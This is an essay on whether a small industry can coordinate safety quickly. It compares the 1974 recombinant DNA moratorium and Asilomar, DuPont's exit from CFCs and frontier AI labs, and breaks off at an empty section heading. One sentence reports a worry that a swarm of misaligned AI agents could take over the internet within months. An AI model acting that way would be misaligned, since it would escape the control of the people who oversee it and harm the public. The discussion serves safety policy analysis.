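# Few-actor industries and fast safety coordination: recombinant DNA, CFCs and frontier AI

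## Why might a small industry make itself safe quickly?

Only a handful of companies, called frontier AI developers, can train AI models at or near the highest current capability. One hopeful argument about AI safety is based on this small number. Safety measures spread slowly when millions of owners or thousands of firms must each act. If only a handful of companies build the most capable AI, only they need to adopt a measure that works, and the whole industry could have it within months.

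Few companies make cars for the American market, but new safety features still spread slowly because they come only in new cars and owners take years to replace their old ones. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) estimates that a new feature usually takes decades to reach most vehicles. Front crash prevention, which warns a driver of a collision ahead or brakes automatically, went on sale in the United States in 2000. In an earlier bulletin, the institute forecast that it would not reach 95 percent of registered vehicles until 2045, and that a federal mandate could bring some features forward by six years at most. The average passenger vehicle in the country is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council.

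An AI company that runs its model on its own servers doesn't have to wait for customers to replace old versions, because it can change the model once for everyone. It loses this advantage if it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Old copies then stay in use, much as old cars do. The argument therefore depends on few parties controlling the product, and having few makers ensures this only if they keep that control.

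This has two precedents. In July 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked biologists to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. According to Quartz, they feared accidentally producing cancer-causing agents. In February 1975, about 150 scientists and physicians met at Asilomar in California to plan a way forward. The Center for Genetics and Society judges that the halt, which was unprecedented in basic research, worked.

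The other precedent concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foams and that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. DuPont, the American company that was the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1988 that it would stop making them. Governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) cites for its nearly universal membership.

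Writers on AI already cite both cases. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents Asilomar as a demonstration that high-risk research can continue under careful controls without sacrificing progress. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the CFC phase-out in support of a single international body for the most advanced AI. Katja Grace checked the usual story of Asilomar against the sources. According to a summary by the AI safety institute MIRI, she found that the conference appears to have improved laboratory safety in general and plausibly averted regulation, but that the specific dangers that prompted it turned out to be effectively nonexistent. The biologists may well have acted fast, but the hazard they acted against did not prove real, and in that respect the CFC case is the harder test.

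### Fixes and restraint

An industry can make itself safer through safety fixes or restraint. A safety fix changes how a company makes or runs a product to reduce danger while keeping the product on offer. Restraint means forgoing, reducing or delaying something the company could do and would gain from. For example, an AI developer makes a safety fix when it adds a program that monitors its AI agents and blocks dangerous actions, because customers keep their agents. It exercises restraint when it delays training a more capable model even though it has the chips and staff to start today. A developer may well be willing to add the monitor but not to delay the model.

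Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, made a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had long argued for investment in risk prevention, but now wrote that this was no longer enough and that companies also had to practise "pacing". This means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting all training.

How much the difference matters depends on how safety research works. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives one estimate, using a model of three labs racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure Gan takes from a worked scenario rather than data. Forcing every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research, up from 5 percent, lowers the chance to 53.6 percent. Limiting research speed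 across all the labs, so that the same progress takes 69 months instead of 18, lowers it to 4.1 percent.

Much of that gap comes from Gan's assumptions about learning. In the model, five times the computing power produces only about 1.6 times as much safety learning, and half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power, so extra months add far more safety learning than extra chips. If safety research responds better to resources than Gan assumes, the gap would be smaller. But the point about incentives doesn't depend on the exact numbers. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

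Whether a safety measure is a fix or restraint depends partly on how much companies give up to adopt it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* floats a rule under which companies would devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that they publish. Either requirement alone might pass for a fix, but together they leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable, which is restraint. A statement that an industry "adopted a safety measure within months" therefore means little unless we also know what the companies gave up.

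### Why each company might wait for the other

Free-riding means gaining from others' restraint without showing any. In an invented example, two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to slow down. If either does, both gain 3 from the added safety, but the one that slows loses 4 in business. If both slow, each gains 6 and loses 4, so each ends up 2 better off. If only A slows, A ends up 1 worse off and B gains 3. Each company does better by not slowing, whatever the other does, so neither slows and both get 0 instead of 2.

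If the measure costs 2 instead of 4, A gains 3 from acting alone, so it goes ahead whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Free-riding is an obstacle only when the cost is between what one company gains from its own action (3) and what the two gain together (6). Below 3, they need no agreement. Above 6, even an agreement would leave them worse off, though the public might still want one, since these sums don't include its safety. An industry can therefore adopt inexpensive fixes quickly but refuse restraint, even if its managers care just as much about safety in both cases.

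People inside the AI companies describe their position in these terms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that no lab could ease off alone under "intense competitive pressure". (A prisoner's dilemma is the economists' name for a game like the one between A and B when slowing costs 4.)

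In a real rivalry, unlike in the example, A's lost business may go to B, so restraint also changes who leads. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a slowdown without coordination could let the "least cautious" players catch up (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On that view, a careful company that slows alone might even leave the world less safe. This is a respectable reason for carrying on, but also a very convenient one, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much it influences a company's decision. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the related claim that regulation gives away strategic position because others free-ride on the resulting safety research while they race ahead. It argues that the historical evidence contradicts this claim.

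The closeness that lets a safety measure spread through a small industry in months may also let companies drop safeguards just as fast. Some AI companies assess their own risks relative to those of competitors, and GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that under such policies a single defector could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at the same time.

### When the clock starts and stops

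Any claim about speed depends on when the counting starts, so cases can be compared using three dates. The warning date is when informed people first raised the danger publicly, the commitment date is when the main actors promised to act, and the compliance date is when their conduct had changed.

Leaded petrol shows how much the choice of starting date matters. Removing the lead was a safety fix because drivers could still buy petrol. *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021) reports that Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, used up its supplies in July 2021, nearly a century after doctors first warned about it. Our World in Data puts more weight on a later start, 1969, when the first clinical studies to show toxic effects in humans appeared. People had worried about lead for much of the first half of the twentieth century, but others quickly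 dismissed their concerns for lack of evidence. Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely in 1986.

The first national ban came 17 years after the clinical evidence. Sales ended 19 years after the UN Environment Programme launched its campaign against the fuel in 2002. All of these intervals are correct, and an advocate can choose among them. Counting from the first public warning is the strictest rule, and arguably unfair to an industry when the warning was a guess. Counting from the commitment makes everyone look faster, because it leaves out the years of argument beforehand.

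Another weakness of the commitment date is that promises can come very fast. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. These endorsements establish only a commitment date. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) named competition, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to turning the promise into a coordinated effort.

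Speed can also be measured by how long before the harm a response begins. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) treats action as early if it begins at least fifteen years before the predicted event. One of its cases is the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and by 1936 had persuaded the British authorities to keep the patent secret. The bomb came in 1945, only about eleven years after the patent. By this measure, a quick response can still be late. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he is right, a measure that reached every frontier developer in a year might still arrive too late, even though a year is shorter than any interval in the history of leaded petrol.

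### What else might have to be true

Having few actors is only one possible explanation for a fast response. An enabling condition is a feature of a case that made quick restraint more likely. There are at least seven to look for, and whether each holds for AI is an open question.

- Are the capable actors few? The AI Futures Project assumes three frontier companies in its worked example. Six companies signed the White House accord, one of them the chipmaker Nvidia, so even the count depends on what one is counting.
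- Is restraint cheap, or is there a profitable substitute? For A and B, a fall in cost from 4 to 2 removed the need for any agreement.
- Do the actors share evidence of the danger? The biologists of 1974 stopped on suspicion. Tobacco companies had their own research linking cigarettes to cancer, and as Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, recount, they went on selling them and paid for campaigns of denial for decades.
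- Can each check what the others do? Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can race or pause. Restraint can hold between them without a government if the danger is high enough, but it becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheat can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside each company.
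- May they lawfully agree? Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from jointly holding back. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats fear of antitrust action as a deterrent to cooperation on safety.
- Is there someone to enforce the agreement? The White House accord sets no penalties.
- Is an outsider ready to fill the gap? American labs and policymakers fear, Axios reported, that a unilateral slowdown would hand the lead to China, where open-weight models are closing the distance. *Agreements Have a Clock* carries the same difficulty up to governments: two countries can both gain from mutual restraint, but only while each still has time to answer a secret advance by the other.

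These conditions can probably replace one another, at least in part. Drug companies compete intensely to reach the market first, yet Grey and Segerie find that they rarely race to the bottom on safety. They credit heavy liability, regulators who reject unsafe drugs, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. The drug industry does not need to be small to stay careful. Similarly, a cheap enough substitute might make inspection almost unnecessary, because nobody would gain much by cheating. The effect of small numbers is therefore hard to isolate. If the biologists and DuPont each had few rivals and some other advantage, their speed alone doesn't show which mattered. Cases in which a small group had few other advantages will be more informative.

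## How did biologists halt recombinant DNA experiments, and did the halt survive commerce?

The moratorium of July 1974 grew out of a decision by Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, three years earlier, to drop an experiment. The laboratory was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz planned to copy the virus's genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, was appalled, because bacteria carrying tumour genes might escape and spread among people. He telephoned Berg to object on 28 June, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

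Berg argued back, then consulted colleagues, most of whom shared Pollack's unease. One of them, the virologist David Baltimore, recalled that they thought the danger was small but couldn't argue that it was zero. By the time Berg suspended the work that winter, Mertz had already decided to have nothing more to do with it.

Their restraint put them at a disadvantage. In 1972 Mertz and a Stanford colleague, Ronald Davis, found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA into pieces with "sticky" ends that rejoin easily. This made it far simpler to combine DNA from different species. Mertz used the method to make SV40 hybrids, but sterilised them instead of testing whether they would multiply in bacteria. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) then applied it to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. By March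 1973 they had recombinant DNA multiplying in *E. coli*. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that the suspension in Berg's laboratory inadvertently gave them the opening. Cohen and Boyer, not Mertz, later got the patents. The risk of losing out to a rival in this way might stop a company from slowing down alone, but Berg's laboratory took that risk without any agreement.

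### From a private objection to a moratorium

In January 1973, two years before the better-known Asilomar conference, about 100 scientists met there to discuss the hazards of working with tumour viruses. Some thought precautions were not worthwhile. Francis Black of Yale said that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and all of them had been exposed, though nobody had fallen ill.

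Concern spread that June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, where Boyer announced the plasmid results. Participants voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and by a smaller majority to make the letter public. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote that nobody had yet established a hazard but that it would be prudent to set up a study committee. *Science* printed their letter in September 1973. Pollack's call had been private, so this letter is the better candidate for the date of the warning.

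The academy passed the problem to Berg. Other scientists were telephoning him for the materials they needed to try the technique, and when he asked whether they had thought about the dangers, he found that they hadn't, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Time's *Doomsday* reported that some were planning the type of tumour virus experiment he had given up. On 17 April 1974 Berg convened a small committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its members produced their statement in just a day of meetings, Baltimore (2017) recalls in *Asilomar*. Their letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974, and also in *Nature* and the academy's journal. Its eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure.

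The signatories of the Berg letter asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** meant building new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, where their strain did not already have it. It also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
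- **Type 2** meant joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not halt, plans for a third type of experiment, which joined ordinary animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or bacterial viruses. They urged caution because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. They put no limit on other recombinant DNA work, such as combining harmless genes from related bacteria.

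The decision to treat the third type of experiment differently from the first two was partly tactical. Baltimore later explained that the case against the first two was obvious enough for people to agree with it without much thought. The arguments about the third were vaguer, and a strong position on it would have made the whole statement harder for people to accept.

The third type also had the most commercial potential. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog genes into bacteria. In May 1974 *The New York Times* reported the result and raised the prospect of bacteria that make insulin for diabetics. Two months later, the Berg letter left that line of work to each scientist's judgement, so the committee was asking scientists to give up less.

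The Berg letter was published ten months after the Singer-Söll letter and three years after Pollack's call. Compliance followed the commitment almost immediately, because most scientists could comply by not starting the experiments. The Berg letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The halt lasted seven months, until that meeting ended.

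### Agreement and dissent at Asilomar

Scientists from 16 countries gathered at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Baltimore opened by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The participants struggled to agree even on laboratory hazards. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted whether or not guidelines replaced it.

Berg credits two things with breaking the deadlock. The British biologist Sydney Brenner proposed using crippled strains of bacteria that couldn't live outside a laboratory, which let scientists discuss how to make an experiment safer instead of only whether to allow it. Then, on the last evening, a group of lawyers explained who would be liable if somebody got hurt. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, alarmed the audience most by warning that they could face lawsuits and federal labour inspectors in their laboratories.

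The organisers drafted a statement overnight. They had intended to present it as their own, without a vote, because they expected to lose. Brenner asked for a vote anyway, and no more than five or six people voted against any part of it.

Agreement was probably weaker than the vote suggests. Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted no, and Cohen said that people with contrary views were afraid to voice them. Members of the plasmid panel were angry that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. The organisers declined to publish that panel's full report, partly because they feared it would look like a minority opinion. They also edited the statement after the vote, and the biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained that the final version differed in several significant respects from the one he had voted on. But outright opposition was rare, and the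 dissenters didn't walk out and resume the deferred experiments.

### How containment let the work resume

The Asilomar statement replaced the halt with graded restrictions. The NIH advisory committee adopted interim rules based on it the next day, and the full guidelines followed in mid-1976 (Distillations dates them to 23 June, while the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives July). Each permitted experiment received two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the bacteria.

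| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols (fine airborne droplets) |
| P3 | The whole laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known pathogens |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
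| EK2 | K-12 altered so that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers have checked by feeding it to animals |

Under the guidelines, a scientist first identified which of three classes an experiment belonged to: "shotgun" experiments, which put random fragments of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*; transfers of genes from sources such as viruses and plasmids into *E. coli*; and experiments that used animal viruses as carriers. The source of the DNA and the likely danger then determined the P and EK levels.

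The P level of containment reduced how many bacteria escaped, and the EK level reduced how many of those survived. If ten billion EK2 bacteria went down a drain and one in 100 million survived, about 100 would remain. Better physical containment that cut the spill to a hundredth of its size would reduce the expected number of survivors to one.

But the EK2 figure was too optimistic. The strains' designers had disabled genes that the bacteria needed to make certain nutrients, assuming that escaped cells would starve. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace (*The Asilomar Conference*, 2015) that he and his colleagues had since tested such strains and found that they could live on the contents of burst wild *E. coli*, which occur in the same places. If the organisms had been dangerous, this part of the protection would have been weaker than everybody believed.

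The scheme got work moving because it gave scientists a way to make a worrying experiment acceptable, which the moratorium had not. They could move to a more secure laboratory or use a weaker bacterium. A small class of experiments remained off limits. The rest could proceed under safety rules that the NIH could relax or tighten as evidence came in.

But the scheme also covered work that the moratorium had not. Biologists now rated animal DNA as especially hazardous because they suspected it contained dormant tumour viruses. Copying the human insulin gene, which the Berg letter had only asked people to think about, required a P4 laboratory. Watson remembered waiting a couple of years, rather than seven months, before his laboratory could do what it wanted. Others thought the rules were too lax. In 1975, 48 biologists complained in a petition to the NIH that a draft had substantially lowered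 the safety standards.

### Why did people comply?

The National Library of Medicine and Grace both describe compliance with the moratorium as universal, while Baltimore says the only known violation occurred in the Soviet Union. Nobody enforced the moratorium, and much of the testimony comes from the people who organised it, so it is safer to say that no other violation is known than that compliance was universal. Such wide compliance is still plausible, because academic biologists work for publication and credit and could have gained little from a forbidden experiment they kept secret.

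The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that the field's small size made a voluntary consensus easier, but the histories include no count of the laboratories that had the technique. Some 140 people attended the Gordon conference and about 150 attended Asilomar, which suggests a close community but more than a handful of actors. The technique was also spreading fast. Watson said it needed only a child's mind to master, and Berg recalled that anyone could buy the ingredients. The scientists acted partly because they could see that more people would soon be able to use it.

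The group whose opinion counted was much smaller. The eleven signatories included the inventors of the method and some of the world's best-known molecular biologists, and they accepted the same limits they asked of others. Baltimore set aside his plans to use the technique on poliovirus. The academy backed the request, and three leading journals published it. Many of the signatories had also lived through the arguments over Vietnam and the atomic bomb, which left them receptive to the idea that scientists are responsible for what they make.

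Naming particular experiments probably mattered too, because a general appeal for caution would have let each scientist decide that it applied to someone else. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack admitted that he was free to worry because his own work didn't depend on the technique, and that he would otherwise probably have found a reason not to.

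The later guidelines had force because the NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, and Baltimore told Grace that the agency provided upward of 90 percent of research funds at the time. Two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, did the same. Funding explains the earlier moratorium less well because, as Grace points out, people observed it without any enforcement. Still, the NIH's director promised prompt action on the committee's recommendations on the day Berg announced them, so scientists could guess that their main funder favored them.

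They also feared that outsiders would take control. Brenner warned repeatedly at Asilomar that if the scientists did nothing, the public would condemn them and legislation would follow. A short pause was a small sacrifice by comparison. It also had an expected end, because the Berg letter announced the coming conference. According to Distillations, Watson had suggested including the announcement partly to limit the delay.

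The moratorium therefore had several advantages besides the small size of the field. Its scope was narrow, it had a likely end date, its leaders bound themselves to it, and one funder dominated the field. It also came before there was an industry to resist it.

### The insulin race

The technique was already attracting commercial interest. Cohen filed an invention disclosure with Stanford on 24 June 1974, a month before the Berg letter appeared with his signature. Stanford applied for a patent that November, during the moratorium. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety discussions. Robert Helling, a co-author of Cohen's who thought he was also an inventor, asked about the application at Asilomar, but Cohen refused to discuss it. None of this broke the moratorium, which covered experiments, not patents. But two of the people calling for it stood to be credited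 with an increasingly valuable invention. Cohen maintained that he would not gain personally and that the money should go to the university.

Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, in April 1976, more than a year after the moratorium ended. The halt therefore never faced commercial pressure, though the guidelines that replaced it did, with mixed results.

Boyer's group, Howard Goodman's at UCSF and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard were racing to copy the insulin gene. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, began inserting rat insulin DNA into a plasmid called pBR322. He believed it was approved, but the NIH had not yet certified it. Goodman's group learned of the mistake on 4 February. According to Yi, the group still kept working with the clones into March and showed that one of them contained the insulin sequence.

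The group eventually destroyed the clones and published a version of the experiment using a different plasmid that the NIH had certified. Some still suspected that the group had not done this experiment as described, because it had finished only three weeks after the certification. The breach came to light after rumours led UCSF to investigate, not through an NIH inspection. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had worked so fast under the rules, while a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments.

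The original error may well have been innocent, but carrying on after 4 February is harder to excuse, and it suggests that people in a race lose patience with paperwork. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory at that time wrote that among the young scientists it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". These university researchers depended on NIH money, but the agency's control of funding did not prevent the lapse. The breach may still have harmed UCSF, since Yi notes that the allegations raised doubts about whether it could patent its insulin clones.

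Genentech legally avoided the guidelines' strict rules on natural human DNA by using a synthetic gene. The rules were strict because nobody knew what else a natural fragment might contain, a risk that a gene built to a known design avoided. Boyer didn't want to work in a P4 laboratory, so in February 1977 he arranged for chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build the insulin gene from scratch. Arthur Riggs, one of the scientists there, later confirmed that the recombinant DNA controversy had changed the plan. By September 1978 the partners had bacteria making human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech.

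Gilbert's team ended up in a P4 laboratory in Britain, where it could clone only rat genes. Yi suggests that without Asilomar a different competitor might have won. If so, the rules let the race continue but rewarded the group that found a route with less suspected danger. That is a fairly good outcome for a safety rule, but it depended on such a route existing.

### Companies that did not need NIH money

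The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. At public hearings in 1976, critics called this an obvious gap. In a paper on human insulin, the first commercial health product of recombinant DNA, Johnson notes that work on the product began before any federal guidelines existed for large-scale or commercial production.

Grace finds that companies followed the guidelines anyway, and more rigorously than most academic laboratories. Berg's explanation is that companies had more to lose and could afford to build secure facilities. Neighbours might picket a plant or shut it down if they learned that the company was dodging safety rules. Baltimore adds the threat of bad publicity. Both were defending a system they had helped to create, so their word that everyone in industry complied shouldn't settle the matter. But the incentive they describe was real, and Genentech's choice of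 the synthetic gene is consistent with it.

Companies also had little chance to defect early, because much of industry was still learning the technique when the rules were strictest. Berg recalled that for the first five or even ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood it, and that his department ran a programme to teach them.

In June 1976 Cohen told a meeting at MIT that Stanford intended to make companies that licensed its patent follow the NIH guidelines. A patent holder can in principle enforce rules on private users whom a funding agency can't reach. Yi is unimpressed, and cites the UCSF breach as a sign that nobody was effectively regulating the technology during the insulin race.

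### City councils, Congress and the end of the rules

The scientists had hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians away. In the short run it drew them in, because press reports from Asilomar alerted the public to possible dangers. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Al Vellucci, called a hearing for 23 June 1976. Two weeks later the city council voted for a three-month moratorium, later extended to six. It also set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. After hearing more than 100 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under rules close to the NIH's, and Cambridge became the first American city to legislate on recombinant DNA.

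Cambridge's moratorium was compulsory and local, and the laypeople who decided how it should end reached much the same answer as the scientists had. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation around Boston enabled the commercial biotechnology industry to operate and did not hinder research. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

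By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none passed. One proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the NIH guidelines. Another, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have required laboratories to get a license from a commission made up mostly of non-scientists. Berg, who had started the affair, spent much of this period lobbying against such laws, and told one senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

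In February 1978 Berg drafted a follow-up to his 1974 letter. By then, scientists had carried out more than 250 recombinant DNA studies and seen no sign of harm. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill. By the end of the year the NIH had loosened its guidelines, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. It made the guidelines voluntary in 1981 and later dropped most of what remained.

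Scientific evidence and commercial interest both favoured relaxing the restrictions, so this case can't show whether the rules would have held if the experiments had looked dangerous but profitable. Berg later said, cynically, that Congress lost interest when Genentech's founding and first sale of shares showed that the technique would be commercially important. The dates only partly support him, because Genentech first sold shares in October 1980, two years after Kennedy had given up and the NIH had begun to relax its rules, though the insulin announcement of September 1978 could have had some influence. By then the experiments had a clean safety record, and biologists had also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria seem unable to process, so a stray animal gene was unlikely to work in *E. coli*.

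### The critics and the replies

Historians' main complaint is that insiders drew up a narrow agenda. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, objected that Asilomar dealt with the hazards of experiments the participants wanted to do, but ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. Few participants came from the health sciences, and none represented environmental interests. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but decided not to after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. Alex Capron, a lawyer at the conference, told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was a social decision they weren't competent to make alone.

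Berg and Baltimore both replied that the meeting had worked because it was narrow. Scientists could settle a technical question about containment in three and a half days, but not the ethics of altering human beings, and Berg thought such questions could wait until they became pressing. He pointed to later meetings on embryonic stem cells, where disagreements about when life begins prevented any consensus. Their reply is a good defence of the meeting but a weaker case for using it as a general model. Baltimore himself accepted in 2017 that questions about gene editing are not for scientists alone and need more public involvement.

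The fiftieth anniversary in 2025 brought fresh attention to that model. Hurlbut (2025) writes in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's legacy is less its specific rules than its approach to scientific self-regulation, which people now treat as a precedent to celebrate and copy. Yi (2025) considers the moratorium's intention laudable but says the moratorium failed to address the commercial motives then emerging and demanded sacrifices from pioneers such as Mertz while others collected the patents.

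Other critics say there was never much to fear. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and regretted signing the letter. Baltimore now describes the guidelines as overly strict. Berg conceded that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but maintained that caution was sensible without data. He told Grace that most of the committee had believed the experiments carried little or no risk, though none of them would have put the probability at zero.

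Grace leaves open whether the biologists should have known better. A precaution against an unlikely disaster isn't a mistake just because the disaster doesn't happen. She is less sure that the process would have coped with a real disaster. The participants wanted to get on with their experiments and keep regulators out, and some believed on principle that nobody should ever constrain science. They did pause for seven months, but it is unclear whether they would have closed down a large part of their own field on a moderate suspicion of danger.

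In 2008 Berg wrote that publicly funded scientists should agree with the public on how to regulate a new technology as early as possible, because once company scientists dominate the research it will "simply be too late". Rees also thought that a larger field and stronger commercial pressure would make a voluntary consensus far harder to repeat. The record of the 1970s only partly supports them. The best-documented American breach occurred in a university laboratory, and by Berg's own account the companies followed the rules. But the companies were new to the field then and had neighbours to placate, and Genentech had found another way to make its product.

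## How fast did DuPont give up CFCs, and why?

DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, nine days after scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. The first scientific warning had come almost fourteen years earlier, and DuPont had opposed restrictions for most of that time. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who put off experiments that most of them hadn't started, DuPont had an existing business to give up. It had been selling CFCs since the 1930s, and its customers had built refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and electronics factories around them.

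### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs sold well because they don't burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. Because they hardly react, they also last for decades in the air. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). That study of DuPont's strategy drew on help from company officials.

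Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gas would end up. In a paper in *Nature* in June 1974, they proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The simplest version of what follows has two steps:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide.
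2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair off, and the chlorine is free again.

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise reach the ground. Molina and Rowland told a press conference that losing even 10 percent of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

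DuPont had wondered about the gas before they did. In 1972 it invited the world's CFC manufacturers to a meeting on the chemicals' ecology, saying it would be prudent to investigate any effects on plants and animals. Nineteen companies then set up a joint panel that eventually funded at least $20 million of research.

### The promise of 1975

On 30 June 1975, DuPont said in a *New York Times* advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that some CFCs harmed health by depleting ozone. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a case study hostile to the company, quotes the advertisement. Maxwell and Briscoe cite a similar 1975 pledge to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019) dates the first public promise to 1974.

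DuPont's promise was conditional, and the company reserved the right to decide when the condition had been met. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, finds that DuPont set a tough standard for reputable evidence and challenged Rowland at every turn. Meanwhile, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research. A spokesman said the CFC-related industry contributed more than $8 billion a year and 200,000 jobs to the American economy.

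Some of DuPont's customers acted much faster than DuPont did. In June 1975, a year after the *Nature* paper, Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its aerosol sprays. Other consumer goods companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Resources' *aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* reports that world use fell by about 15 percent between 1974 and 1975 and that the whole drop was in the United States. Other propellants were cheaper, so an aerosol company lost little by switching and could advertise the change.

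Government regulation came after the market had changed. The National Academy of Sciences reported in September 1976 that CFCs do deplete ozone. That December, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held a public meeting on limits for nonessential aerosols. Its head, Russell Train, opened the meeting with a statement on the academy's findings (Train, 1976, *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). A ban on nonessential aerosol uses followed in 1978.

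This left DuPont with too much capacity and little power to raise prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. Most European governments still allowed CFC aerosols, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market by acting alone. This experience of free-riding by others probably helps to explain why DuPont later insisted on international limits.

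### Why the search for substitutes stopped

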